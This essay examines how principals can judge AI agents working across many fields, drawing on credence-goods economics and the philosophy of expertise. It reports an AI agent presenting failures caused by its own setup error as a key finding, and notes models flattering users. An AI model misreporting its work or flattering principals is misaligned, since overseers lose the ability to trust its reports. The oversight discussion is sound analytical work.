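# How people can judge an expert agent whose knowledge spans every field

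## What it means to rely on an expert one cannot judge

An expert knows more about the work than the person paying for it, so that person cannot tell whether the work is good just by looking at it. Instead, people ask a second doctor, insist on a warranty, go by reputation, or wait to see whether the repaired car starts. Nearly all of these habits developed around human experts, who know one field and work among others who know it too. An AI agent that works at expert level in law, medicine, statistics and programming has no human equal across all of its work, and in some parts it may have no equal anywhere. It is an open question which of the old methods still work with such an agent, in particular checking one expert against another, hearing someone argue the opposite side, and asking for work whose correctness is easy to test.

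### Who relies on whom

The *principal* is the person or body, such as a patient, client or hospital board, that relies on the work and wants it done in their interest. The *expert agent*, a person or an AI system, acts for the principal and knows more about the work than the principal does. A *novice* in a field cannot use their own opinions there to judge an expert in it, and most principals are novices in most of the fields whose experts they rely on. A *domain peer* knows enough about the field to judge the expert's work on its merits, but can be much less talented than the expert. For example, a competent mechanic will notice that a celebrated one has fitted the wrong part.

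Some of these relationships call for more wariness than others. In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, the philosopher Alexander Guerrero calls the ones that do "strategic expertise contexts". In these, one side is an expert in a domain, the other is ignorant of that whole domain, and both know this. The expert's interests also differ enough from the novice's to give the novice some reason for doubt, though the expert may be perfectly honest. Examples include a surgeon explaining a bad outcome, a scientist asking for a grant, and a specialist employee dealing with a manager.

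Guerrero argues that expertise does not always make advice safer to accept. Although an expert is more likely to be right than a passer-by, a novice has some independent sense of whether a passer-by's directions are plausible, but almost none when the advice comes from a tax lawyer. Plato asked whether a novice can ever choose well among experts, and Alvin Goldman gave the question its modern form.

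### Goods whose quality stays hidden

Economists sort goods by when the buyer finds out what they are like. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives petrol as an example of an ordinary good, whose characteristics everyone knows in advance. Clothes are a *search good*, which the buyer has to inspect but can inspect in the shop. Wine is an *experience good*, because the buyer finds out what it is like only after opening the bottle. The economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods in 1970. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) then added the *credence good*, with repair services as the typical example. Even after buying and using a credence good, the buyer cannot tell whether it was what they needed.

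Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, use a car with a leaking cooler to show how this can go wrong. The cooler may be broken and need replacing, or only the gasket may have failed, which is much cheaper to fix, and the driver doesn't know which. If the cooler is broken and the mechanic changes only the gasket, the car may run for some days and then leak again. This is *undertreatment*, supplying too little to solve the problem. If only the gasket has failed and the mechanic installs a new cooler, that is *overtreatment*, supplying more than the car needed. If the mechanic changes the gasket but bills for a cooler, that is *overcharging*.

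A driver eventually discovers undertreatment from a puddle under the car, but overtreatment and overcharging leave a car that runs well. As Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) explain in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, the customer can observe afterwards only whether the problem still exists. If it is gone, the customer can't tell a correct repair from an excessive one.

Which kind of cheating to expect depends on what the customer can see. Suppose a car needs only a new gasket, and the garage gets paid only if the car works afterward. If the customer never sees what the mechanic did, the garage has no reason to fit an unnecessary cooler, since it can fit the gasket, bill for a cooler and save the cost of the part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the everyday advice to ask for the old part to be put in the trunk. A customer who does this can no longer be billed for a cooler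 that was never fitted, but the garage may now be tempted to fit one the car doesn't need, if that earns it more. So preventing one form of cheating can encourage another. Overcharging at first only moves money from the driver to the mechanic, whereas fitting an unneeded cooler wastes the part. In the long run overcharging does damage too, because drivers who expect it put off repairs.

These terms come from a literature about fraud, but they describe what the customer needed, got and paid for, so they also apply to honest mistakes. This makes them useful for AI agents, where it is often unclear what the motive was or whether "motive" is the right word. Dulleck and Kerschbamer leave aside experts who lack skill or skimp on the diagnosis because those problems are less specific to credence goods, not because they matter less.

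A repair is a credence good only for customers who can't judge whether they need it. A mechanic who takes a car to someone else's garage can look at the cooler and decide, so for a domain peer the repair is in effect an ordinary purchase. Some evidence suggests that experts behave differently when a client is a peer or has one nearby. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of undergoing one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of physicians and their families. Doctors' families may also be healthier, or warier of surgery for other reasons, so the gap isn't a clean measure of overtreatment. But it is what one would expect if surgeons recommend fewer doubtful operations to patients who can judge the advice or ask a relative who can.

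### Specialists judging specialists

People without a doctor in the family rely on institutions, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer list several. Under a warranty, the repairer bears the cost of undertreatment. When doctors and pharmacies are kept separate, the person who prescribes a drug does not profit from selling it. Because part of a taxi fare is fixed, drivers earn more by carrying many passengers, which makes a long detour less attractive. In many repair trades, the chamber of commerce publishes standard work-times, so customers can compare their bill with the usual number of hours.

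A driver can consult a table of standard work-times without knowing anything about coolers, but a useful table has to come from people who know how long the job takes. Similarly, a court hearing a malpractice claim calls other doctors as witnesses, and a journal sends a chemistry paper to chemists. The taxi fare is a partial exception because it works on the taxi driver's incentives, so nobody has to check the route. In many cases, the principal's ignorance does limited harm because the principal can reach the expert's peers in the field, if only through a price list.

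Each of those peers covers a narrower area than their predecessors did. Jones (2009) explains why in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*. As technology advances, each new generation of innovators has more to learn before it can add anything. They can study for longer or specialize more narrowly. Both responses reduce what one person can do alone, so innovation comes to depend more on teams. This fits the publication record, where the average paper in science and engineering had just under two authors in the mid-1950s and three and a half by 2000. The average also rose in mathematics, where researchers had traditionally worked alone.

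The members of such a team are novices in one another's fields. The statistician on a drug trial takes the chemistry on trust, and the chemist does the same with the statistics. Human expertise as a whole still covers an enormous range of subjects, but each person has only a small part of it, and assembling the right people for a job takes time and money.

### Breadth and depth

The burden of knowledge limits what one person's education can cover, but an AI system doesn't have to choose between cardiology and contract law. We therefore need to distinguish two qualities that the word "superhuman" usually combines. *Breadth* is the number of fields in which an agent works at expert level, and *depth* is how far it exceeds the people in any one of them. A chess engine plays far better than any person but works in only one field. Another agent could match a decent specialist in fifty fields without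 beating the best people in any of them.

The number of fields an agent works in can be counted, at least roughly. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents on real professional projects, covers all 55 industries in an American classification of occupations, while the closest earlier tests covered 16 and 14. Supplying the projects took more than 300 practitioners, which gives some idea of how many experts would have to be available to judge an agent that did all of that work.

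OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks from reprogramming a keyboard to rebuilding a notoriously hard literature course, and judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees on its own work.

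### Three situations a principal can be in

Suppose a hospital wants a dosing plan for an antibiotic that the kidneys clear from the blood and that damages hearing if too much builds up. The plan needs pharmacology to model how quickly a given patient clears the drug, statistics to estimate that speed from a few blood samples, and software to turn the estimate into the next dose at the bedside. The hospital gives the whole job to one AI agent. How well the hospital can judge the result depends on who else can judge it.

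The easiest situation is one with an *outside peer*. The plan is fairly conventional, and some clinical pharmacologist knows enough statistics and programming to read all of it. The hospital's managers lack this expertise, but they can find someone who has it. They then face the familiar problems of which pharmacologist to choose, who pays, and whether the reviewer has reasons of their own to approve the plan without proper scrutiny.

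*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an episode from an earlier round of the same tests that shows the value of such a reader. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Epoch's staff, who run experiments like this themselves, recognised a mistake in the setup, but a client without that background would probably have taken the failures for an interesting result.

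The problem is harder with *split peers*, where someone can judge each part of the work but nobody can judge the whole. Suppose the hospital's dosing plan is now so specialised that it needs three reviewers. The pharmacologist finds the model of clearance correct but doesn't read the statistical part. The statistician sees that the method pools blood samples from the past three days, which is sound if clearance stays constant over that time, but doesn't know how fast a very sick patient's kidneys can fail. The software engineer confirms that the program implements the specification exactly. All three approve the plan. If a patient's kidneys fail between Monday and Thursday, the plan will still set Thursday's dose partly by how well they worked on Monday.

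A human team doing the same job would have no single peer either. But to do the job, the team's statistician would have to explain the three-day window to the pharmacologist, who might well object. When one agent does everything, people never have that conversation.

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, start from a similar problem: even the best human experts know one narrow area, and some AI work will span too many fields for any of them to verify alone. They point out that a specialist can still help, because specialists are good at ruling things out. A cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease may still know that it isn't heart disease.

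In this scheme, every question has K possible answers, each belonging to a different specialty, and a randomly chosen specialist says whether the right answer is the one in their own field. If q is the share of questions on which the AI system avoided the excluded answer, among those where the specialist said no, then (K − 1)q − (K − 2) is an unbiased estimate of the system's accuracy. With four options and a system that avoids the excluded answer 90% of the time, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Each exclusion carries much less information than a full answer would, so at that level of accuracy an equally precise estimate takes nearly four times as many exclusions as full answers.

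The arithmetic works for a diagnosis, where the correct answer lies inside one specialty and specialists in the others can say it isn't theirs. In the dosing plan, each reviewer can rightly approve one part, but the error is in how two of the parts fit together.

Finally, there may be *no peer* for any part of the agent's work. Suppose its model of clearance depends on interactions among hundreds of genes that no pharmacologist has worked out, its estimator depends on a theorem that the agent proved last week and no statistician has yet understood, and its program runs to a million lines in a style no engineer would write. The three reviewers can all read their sections, but none of them can judge on the merits whether the section is right. Like the driver whose car runs, the hospital can then look only at results. It can measure drug levels and count recoveries, but a patient who recovers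 might have recovered on half the dose, and hearing loss may not appear until months after discharge.

Through breadth alone, an agent that only matches a competent specialist in each of three fields can produce work that no single person can judge, though different specialists could each judge a part. For nobody to be able to judge any part, the agent also needs more depth than the specialists in every field the work touches. One agent can put its principal in all three situations in one afternoon, drafting a routine lease that any property lawyer could review, then the dosing plan, then a proof that nobody can follow. The principal, a novice in all of these fields, may not be able to tell which situation they are in.

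## Economic models of experts who know more than their customers

A principal who cannot judge an expert's work can still decide how to pay for it, and economists have worked out how far the right payment can make the expert honest. Most of them build on the model that Dulleck and Kerschbamer published in 2006, in which the expert cares only about money and never makes a wrong diagnosis. Because the model excludes honest mistakes, economists can use it to calculate exactly when cheating is profitable.

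### A garage with two repairs

A car has broken down with either a small problem or a big one. A cheap repair fixes only the small problem, while an expensive repair fixes both. The driver knows how likely each problem is, but not which one the car has. The garage posts a price for each repair, and the driver then decides whether to bring the car in. The garage finds out what is wrong only after the driver brings it in. It then makes one of the repairs and charges one of the posted prices. In the basic version of the model, the driver can't take the car elsewhere after the diagnosis.

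Dulleck and Kerschbamer later assigned values to this setup for a laboratory experiment with Matthias Sutter. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer and an unsolved one is worth nothing. The two problems are equally likely. The expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and the cheap one costs 2. If they don't trade, each side gets 1.6. An honest seller would spend 4 on average to provide a solution worth 10, which leaves 6 to share, compared with a total of 3.2 if they don't trade.

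With no rules at all, a selfish garage makes the cheap repair on every car and charges the higher of its two prices. Drivers correctly expect this, which limits what they will pay. An even chance of a working car is worth 5 to them, and they get 1.6 by staying at home, so they will pay at most 3.4. Prices in the experiment are whole numbers, so the highest price they will accept is 3. At that price the garage would earn 1, less than the 1.6 it gets by staying out, so nobody trades.

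Competition helps only a little. If drivers can choose among garages, one garage can serve several of them, and earning 1 from each of two drivers is more than 1.6. Trade then takes place at a price of 3, and every driver gets the cheap repair. Dulleck and Kerschbamer calculate that the market achieves less than a seventh of the possible gains.

### When the customer can see the service

If the service is observable, the driver can see which repair the garage made. Like asking for the old part, this rules out overcharging, but the garage can still make the wrong repair. Which repair it prefers depends on each repair's mark-up, the difference between price and cost. The garage can post three kinds of price list.

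| Price list | What the garage does | Highest prices drivers accept | Garage earns per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher mark-up on the cheap repair | Cheap repair for everyone | 3 for the cheap repair | 1 |
| Higher mark-up on the expensive repair | Expensive repair for everyone | 8 for the expensive repair | 2 |
| Equal mark-ups | The repair the car needs | 6 for the cheap repair, 10 for the expensive one | 4 |

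A driver who expects the garage to make the expensive repair whatever is wrong is sure of a working car and will pay 8 for it. If the mark-up is the same on both repairs, the driver is just as sure of a working car and pays 8 on average, but the garage spends 4 on average instead of 6. That saving makes the honest price list the most profitable one. Because the garage earns 4 on either repair, it loses nothing by making the right one, so the driver can rely on comparing the two mark-ups without having to trust the garage.

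To do that, the driver has to know what each repair costs the garage, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit is a very strong assumption. They also assume that an expert with nothing to gain either way does the right thing, though even a slight dislike of cheating would ensure that.

Many garages set standard times for each job and charge the same hourly rate for all of them, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that this may be a real case of equal mark-ups. Whether the mark-ups are equal in practice depends on how busy the garage is. They discuss a model by Winand Emons in which experts have limited capacity. When experts have more work than they can handle, extra time on one car takes time away from another, so equal profit per hour keeps them honest. When they have time to spare, extra work displaces nothing, and an hourly rate rewards them for finding more to do. A company that bills for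 an AI agent by computing time would face the same temptation whenever some of its computers were idle.

This remedy requires someone to recognise which service the expert supplied, which can be hard even in a garage. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that the driver must know that the old part came from their own car and be able to tell an oil filter from an air filter.

When the hospital orders a dosing plan, the agent could either adapt a standard formula or fully study the hospital's patients. An outside peer could tell which it had done by reading the plan. With split peers, each of the three reviewers could confirm that the agent had done the full work in their own field, but none could confirm that it had checked the parts against each other, so the agent's supplier could charge for that check whether or not the agent had made it.

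With no peer, the hospital can't tell a million lines of careful work from a million lines of padding. A log of computing time would help somewhat, because the hospital could see how much calculation it had paid for. But it still wouldn't know whether that was the right calculation, just as a stranger in a taxi can read the distance on the meter without knowing whether there was a shorter route.

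### Making the expert pay for failure

Under liability the garage has to solve the problem, but the driver can't see how, so the garage makes the cheapest repair that works and charges its higher price. Drivers expect this, so they look only at the higher price and accept anything up to 8. The garage spends 4 on average and earns 4, as it did with equal mark-ups. As only one price matters, the garage may as well post a flat fee. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of health maintenance organisations, American bodies that provide care to members for a constant price per person.

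In the laboratory, liability worked far better than letting customers see the service, which made little difference, although in theory the two work equally well.

The flat fee prevents overtreatment only because the garage pays for the extra work. An agent that writes a dosing plan doesn't pay for the drug, and neither does its supplier. If the supplier owes compensation whenever an infection persists, its safest course is to have the agent recommend a high dose, even though that puts the patient's hearing at risk. To prevent this, the hospital would have to make the supplier liable for hearing loss and every other harm that an excessive dose might cause, which requires someone to know what those harms are.

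Liability also needs a customer, and usually a court, who can recognise that the problem remains unsolved. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give several reasons why this is harder than it sounds:

- A longer warranty catches more of the repairs that fail late, but it also covers breakdowns that the garage didn't cause, and it gives the owner less reason to look after the car.
- Many illnesses have no reliable cure, so a failed treatment doesn't show that the doctor did too little.
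- A court cannot measure pain. The patient may exaggerate it to win compensation, and the doctor may insist that the treatment worked.

Still, liability requires less knowledge than inspecting the work. If the supplier has to pay whenever the result is bad, regardless of fault, the court doesn't need to understand the dosing plan. This matters most when expertise is split among peers, because three expert witnesses could each truthfully testify that their own part was sound even though the patient had plainly received an overdose.

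It can work even without a peer, as long as failure is obvious and comes soon, as when a program crashes. Hearing loss that appears months after discharge in a seriously ill patient who took several drugs does not meet this condition, though an outside peer could at least help separate the possible causes.

Data support the assumption that experts respond to mark-ups. Japanese doctors often sell the drugs they prescribe, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a study by Toshiaki Iizuka in which mark-ups affected what doctors prescribed even after he adjusted for patients' health. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite an analysis of American Medicare records from 1999 to 2005, in which orders for MRI scans rose steeply after doctors who weren't radiologists bought scanners and could bill for the scans themselves.

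The claim that sellers will therefore choose honest prices has much less support. Hourly rates and flat fees fit it, but sellers may use them because they are convenient. The result also requires all customers to be alike, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede is never strictly true. When some drivers are more likely than others to have the big problem, a garage without competitors makes the most profit by offering two deals. One is an honest diagnosis at a good profit. The other is the expensive repair at a discount with no real diagnosis, which appeals to drivers who probably need that repair, but some of them get it without needing it.

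### Asking a second expert

So far the driver has had to stay with the first garage. In *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, Wolinsky (1993) showed that when customers can go on to another expert, their searching can lead experts to specialise in different levels of service. Dulleck and Kerschbamer reproduce this result in a model where experts are liable for failure and customers can't see which service they get.

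With the same numbers, competing garages under liability would charge a flat fee of 4, their average cost. Suppose each diagnosis costs the driver 1 in time and fees, so a driver spends 5 in all. A new garage then offers to fix only small problems, for 2.50, and turns away cars with big ones. Drivers gain by trying it first, because their average total falls to 4.75 even though half of them must go on to a second garage. But the flat-fee garages now see only big problems, which cost 6 each to fix, so they have to raise their price. In the end, some garages charge 2 for small problems and others charge 6 for big ones.

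None of the garages cheats. A cheap garage that falsely reported a big problem would lose the customer, and liability stops it from selling a cheap repair when the car needs a bigger one. Drivers now spend 5.50 on average instead of 5 because of the extra diagnoses. With these numbers, the market splits this way whenever a diagnosis costs less than 2.

Customers in Wolinsky's model only have to notice whether the car runs and make sure that the second garage has no financial interest in the first one's advice. They never have to decide which of two experts is right. If the cheap garage earned a commission for referring customers to the other, it would have a reason to report big problems in cars that didn't have them. Keeping the experts' interests separate looks promising for AI agents too, because a principal without any domain peer can still ask about commissions and ownership. It is much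 harder to find out whether two separately owned agents tend to make the same mistakes.

The honest outcome is also fragile. *Search and Competition in Expert Markets* (2026) describes a market in which customers visit experts one after another and get a recommendation and a price from each. Experts in this market may still exaggerate the problem and recommend unnecessary treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer get a similar result when a rule keeps prices within a narrow range. No garage can then specialise by undercutting the others, so garages lie about some of the small problems, and drivers sometimes reject a diagnosis and try another garage.

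Price controls look harmful in that case, but they can help if a diagnosis takes work. In *Second Opinions and Price Competition*, Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003) assumed that an expert has to make an effort to find out what the customer needs, and that the customer can't see whether the expert made it. Customers can see prices, though, and an expert who guesses can charge less than one who has to recover the cost of a careful diagnosis, so price competition can reduce the reward for care. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky found that a competitive market does worse than it could, even given that customers can't observe effort, and that limiting price competition makes people better off.

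In this setting, a second opinion is partly a test of the first expert's effort. Two experts who have both examined the car carefully will probably agree, but so will two who both guess the most common fault or rely on the same misprinted manual. The customer therefore needs to know that the second expert worked separately, and not only that the second expert has a different owner.

When experts make honest errors, two of them can disagree without either lying. Baumann and Rasch (2023) analysed this case in *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets* and found that better diagnosis may bring less benefit than one would expect when the uncertainty is about recognising a minor problem.

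A hospital with an outside peer can ask the peer to settle a disagreement. With split peers, another AI agent of equal breadth can give an opinion on the whole plan, which none of the three reviewers can do. That includes whether a three-day window makes sense for patients whose kidneys may fail. If the two agents disagree about the window, the hospital at least knows what to ask the pharmacologist and the statistician to discuss. A hospital with no peer learns only whether the two agents' opinions match.

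### Experts who are not equally good

*The Role of Diagnostic Ability in Markets for Expert Services* (Liu, Rasch and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption of perfect diagnosis. In its model, some experts always diagnose correctly, and others do so with a probability between one half and one. Experts know which kind they are, but customers don't. Customers can see the treatment, but the expert isn't liable if it fails.

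Ability varies in practice. Liu and colleagues cite research on differences in skill among American radiologists diagnosing pneumonia. They also cite a European survey of antibiotic prescribers, mostly doctors, in which 26% said that at least once in the past week an uncertain diagnosis had led them to prescribe an antibiotic when they would have preferred not to.

A weak expert can be right to ignore their own diagnosis. In the garage example, making the expensive repair on every car produces 10 at a cost of 6, a gain of 4. Following a diagnosis that is right with probability q produces an average gain of 1 + 5q, because the car stays broken only when the garage mistakes a big problem for a small one. If q is below 0.6, making the expensive repair on every car is better. A garage that fitted an unnecessary part for this reason would be responding sensibly to its poor diagnostic ability,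 though a driver who found out would naturally suspect fraud.

Liu and colleagues find that when customers can't tell strong experts from weak ones, an efficient outcome is always possible but not guaranteed. The market can also settle into a state where all experts, including those who know better, sell every customer the expensive treatment. Raising the share of strong experts or making the weak ones somewhat better may not help in such a market. Warranties or fines do help, provided a court can establish whether the treatment worked.

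Something similar could happen with a single agent whose accuracy varies by field. A principal who doesn't know where the agent is strong may ask for the same burdensome precautions everywhere, and so gain nothing from its reliability in the fields where it is nearly always right. Domain peers could measure its accuracy in each field. Without them, the principal has to rely on results, and again faces the difficulties of recognising failure.

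### Models of the market for AI

Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, apply these ideas to companies that sell AI services. Two firms each choose between an unreliable system and a reliable one, which costs more to build and run and is slower to use. The maker of the reliable system can buy a truthful certificate, but only a fraction λ of users understand it, while every user notices the delay. If reliability is worth v to a user and the delay reduces the system's value by ℓ, the average user sees an advantage of λv − ℓ. For example, if v is 10, ℓ is 3 and one user in five understands the certificate, the reliable system's apparent advantage is 2 − 3, or −1, although its true advantage is 7.

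This can produce what Zhang and colleagues call a quality trap, where both firms sell the unreliable system even though everyone together would be better off if one sold a reliable one. They compare three remedies. Standardised certificates increase the number of users who can recognise quality. Minimum standards ban the unreliable system, even for uses where it would be good enough. Liability makes unreliability expensive for the firm, so it works even if no user understands a certificate.

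The trap follows from the assumption that few users understand certificates, but Zhang and colleagues don't estimate how many do. They cite an experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which people could still see algorithmic advice as a credence good after using it repeatedly. They also assume that the certifier can tell the reliable system from the unreliable one. That is reasonable when there is an outside peer. When peers are split across fields, a certificate for each field could be accurate and still miss errors in how the fields fit together. With no peer, the certifier could report only the results of tests whose answers people already know.

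Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, asks what happens when customers can check an expert's advice, for instance with an AI diagnostic tool. In the model, a single expert has to solve the customer's problem but can lie about how serious it is. After hearing the recommendation, the customer can buy a test, and a more accurate test costs more. The expensive treatment costs more than fixing the average problem is worth, so a customer with no further information would refuse it.

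If tests to check the expert are prohibitively expensive, customers turn down treatment that some of them need and gain nothing from the market. If tests are free, customers get the right treatment, but the expert raises prices until they again gain nothing. Customers do best when the price of a test is between these extremes. They can then credibly threaten to leave without buying a test, so the expert has to lower the price of the expensive treatment until a test is worth buying. The expert must still cheat occasionally, because customers wouldn't pay to check an expert who was always honest.

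Kim concludes that cheap AI tools are good for customers as long as checking doesn't become entirely free. The warning about free checking probably depends on there being a single seller. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, competition passes the gains to customers, so a free test would be unlikely to hurt them. Kim's customer also chooses exactly how accurate a test to buy, and so must know how accurate each one is. A hospital could find that out if it had an outside peer, but without one it would be using one system it can't judge to check another.

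Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, look at the whole economy and compare, for each task, the cost of having an AI agent do it with the cost of having a person verify the result. The cost to automate is the complexity of the task divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. The cost to verify is w × t / S, where w is the value of the verifier's time, S is the verifier's experience, and t is how long it takes to find out whether the result is good. t is a fraction of a second for a mistake that a compiler catches, but may be years for an investment in a new company.

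More computing power does not reduce the cost of verification. More experience does, but experienced people are expensive, and verification costs more if their pay rises faster than their speed. So the range of tasks that agents can do cheaply grows faster than the range that people can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues call the difference the measurability gap. They expect firms to deploy agents on tasks in this gap because unverified work is profitable even when it creates risks for others. They warn against using AI to check AI, since the checker may have the same blind spots.

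Unlike the garage models, this account shows how a shortage of time can limit supervision. A person who can judge one agent's work well may be unable to keep up with a hundred agents, so even a principal with an outside peer for every task may run short of the peers' time.

But the widening gap comes from the two formulas, and partly from a definition, rather than from measured costs. When a machine can perform a check, such as running a test on a piece of software, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution instead of verification. The verification that remains therefore depends on human time by definition. How much remains is an empirical question, and the amount could shrink as people find more ways to check work mechanically.

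The formulas also treat tasks one at a time, so they don't allow for split peers, where every part is cheap to verify but the combination isn't. They do allow for a single task that is too expensive to verify. If nobody has any experience of a field, S is close to zero and no budget is large enough.

Catalini and colleagues add a reason to expect fewer peers in future. They argue that people learn to check others' work by doing routine work when they are young, and that agents are taking over this routine work. If this is right, some jobs that an outside peer can judge today will have no peer able to judge them in twenty years, even if agents don't improve.

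## Philosophical arguments about whether a novice can choose an expert

Honest prices and warranties are most useful to a customer who has already found a competent expert. In Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether one person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig thought that people can gain knowledge from experts, but that their reliance is "blind" because they don't have the expert's reasons. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) took this to imply that a layperson can't rationally justify trusting an expert, and looked for evidence that could justify that trust.

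Tyler Burge and Richard Foley hold that trust needs no such evidence to begin with, because being told something is a reason to believe it unless you have a stronger reason not to. Goldman replies that this doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, because the novice has the same reason to believe both and so has to learn something about the speakers. Suppose you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You can reasonably believe the descriptions at first, but no longer can once you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

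### Two rival experts

Goldman assumes that the novice has no time to become an expert before deciding. The novice is therefore in a very different position from a scientist judging a colleague, the case Philip Kitcher had analysed. In Kitcher's *direct calibration*, a scientist compares the colleague's claims with their own opinions about the subject. In *indirect calibration*, the scientist first calibrates other people directly, then relies on their opinions of the colleague. Both methods start from the scientist's own opinions about the subject, and a novice has none that are good enough to use. For example, a pharmacologist can calibrate an AI agent on the drug model in a hospital's dosing plan, but the hospital's manager doesn't know enough pharmacology to use either method.

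Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use instead:

- how the rival experts perform in argument with each other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who assess experts think of them, including any formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that people use this evidence and that it is the right kind, but argues that it only lets them extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the national academies will trust a scientist the academies honour, and someone who trusts rival institutions will trust the people those institutions honour. To find out which of the two is trusting well, a novice would have to settle questions that only experts can settle. Levy compares this to "epistemic trespassing", in which an expert judges questions outside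 their own field. If a virologist is unreliable on the economics of lockdowns, a person with no expertise is unlikely to do better.

### Performance in argument

A novice who can follow an expert's whole argument and see that its premises are true does not need to trust anyone. But most arguments between experts contain statements whose truth the novice cannot determine. Goldman calls these *esoteric*, and calls statements the novice can check *exoteric*. Even when the argument is mostly esoteric, the novice can notice that one expert has a rebuttal to every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman thinks the best explanation may be that the first expert knows more.

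Goldman admits that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Guerrero adds that a good coach would train an expert to respond confidently to every objection, even without a real answer. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to beat genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also good at debating. A careful novice could ignore the delivery and ask each expert whether the other had answered the objection, but the experts might disagree about that too, and the novice would have to judge that dispute as well.

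Fluency is even weaker evidence of expertise in an AI agent. A person's fluency about kidney function is some evidence that they have studied it, but a language model writes fluently about almost anything. Still, a principal can have two copies of an AI system argue opposite sides, which is impossible with people. In a debate between humans, the winner may have had the better case or may just have been the better debater. Two copies have the same ability, so if one does better, that may be because its side was easier to defend. The AI procedure called debate depends on this possibility, and establishing whether it works requires proofs and experiments.

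### Agreement and independence

A second expert who agrees with the first seems to make the claim more likely. Goldman shows when this is true by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis H. The strength of this evidence is the probability that X would believe H if it were true, divided by the probability that X would believe H if it were false. If expert Y agrees, we multiply that ratio by another:

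P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, this second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The obvious case is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The same is true of someone who agrees with X only 40% of the time, if their agreement has no connection to whether X is right.

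For example, suppose a hospital thinks a dosing method is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Expert X calls safe methods safe 80% of the time and unsafe ones safe 20% of the time. X's approval is therefore 4 times as likely if the method is safe as if it is unsafe, which raises the probability that it is safe to 80%. If a second expert, equally accurate and fully independent, also approves, the ratio rises to 16 and the probability to 94%. If the second expert instead agrees with X 90% of the time when X is right and 60% of the time when X is wrong, the ratio rises to 6 and the probability to 86%. If a thousand other experts approve whatever X approves, the probability stays at 80%.

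Goldman describes two ways a second expert's conclusion can be at least partly independent of the first's. The second expert may reach it without relying on the first, for instance by running a separate experiment. Or the second expert may check the first's reasons for flaws the first never considered, and find that the reasons hold up. Goldman thinks a novice can often expect scientists to be critical of one another in this way. When experts are more evenly divided, he warns against simply siding with the larger group, since the smaller one may be more reliable or more independent.

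Levy replies that scientists have to rely on one another, and that how much they should varies by field. A biologist, for example, relies on evolutionary theory without having tested it. Critics of climate science say that its consensus is groupthink, and a novice would need to know the field well to judge whether its scientists defer to one another too much. This seems right about long public disputes, where each side has an explanation for why so many experts support the other. But a principal hiring experts can sometimes ensure that they judge independently, instead of having to detect whether they did. Without knowing any pharmacology, the hospital can send a second reviewer the raw patient data and withhold the first reviewer's conclusion.

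Two AI agents may agree on a wrong answer because they learned the same mistake from the same training data. Bell (2026) notes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that the philosopher Rico Hauswald has restated Goldman's problem for someone choosing between two AI systems. To estimate Goldman's ratio, this person can use questions with known answers and count how often the second system agrees with the first when the first is right and how often it agrees when the first is wrong. Researchers have measured this dependence between models, but only on questions whose answers someone could check.

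Guerrero suggests choosing a hundred experts at random from a register to find the balance of opinion in a field. Running one agent a hundred times is a poor substitute, because it would reveal slips that vary from run to run, but a mistake built into the model would appear every time. The agent may also be echoing the principal, since language models, as Bell mentions, tend to flatter their users. If an agent would have approved any plan the hospital's managers suggested, its approval is no evidence that the plan is good, just as a follower who believes everything a guru says provides no evidence that the guru is right.

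### Appraisal by people who assess experts

Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement. He assumes that an examining body certifies trainees who have mastered what it considers the fundamental methods and basic facts. Levy objects that the novice then faces the same problem in deciding which examiners to trust. In lasting disputes, both sides usually have people with excellent credentials. One of Levy's examples is Frederick Seitz, a former president of the American National Academy of Sciences, who became an ally of the industry-backed campaign to cast doubt on climate science. Guerrero adds that some institutions grant credentials too freely and others are shams.

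Goldman's partial answer is that if a few experts in a field have proved themselves by results anyone can see, a novice can reasonably give some weight to their opinions of other people and to the students they have trained. The chain of appraisals then has a starting point that doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. This works well for surgeons, but less well in fields where results are disputed or take decades to appear.

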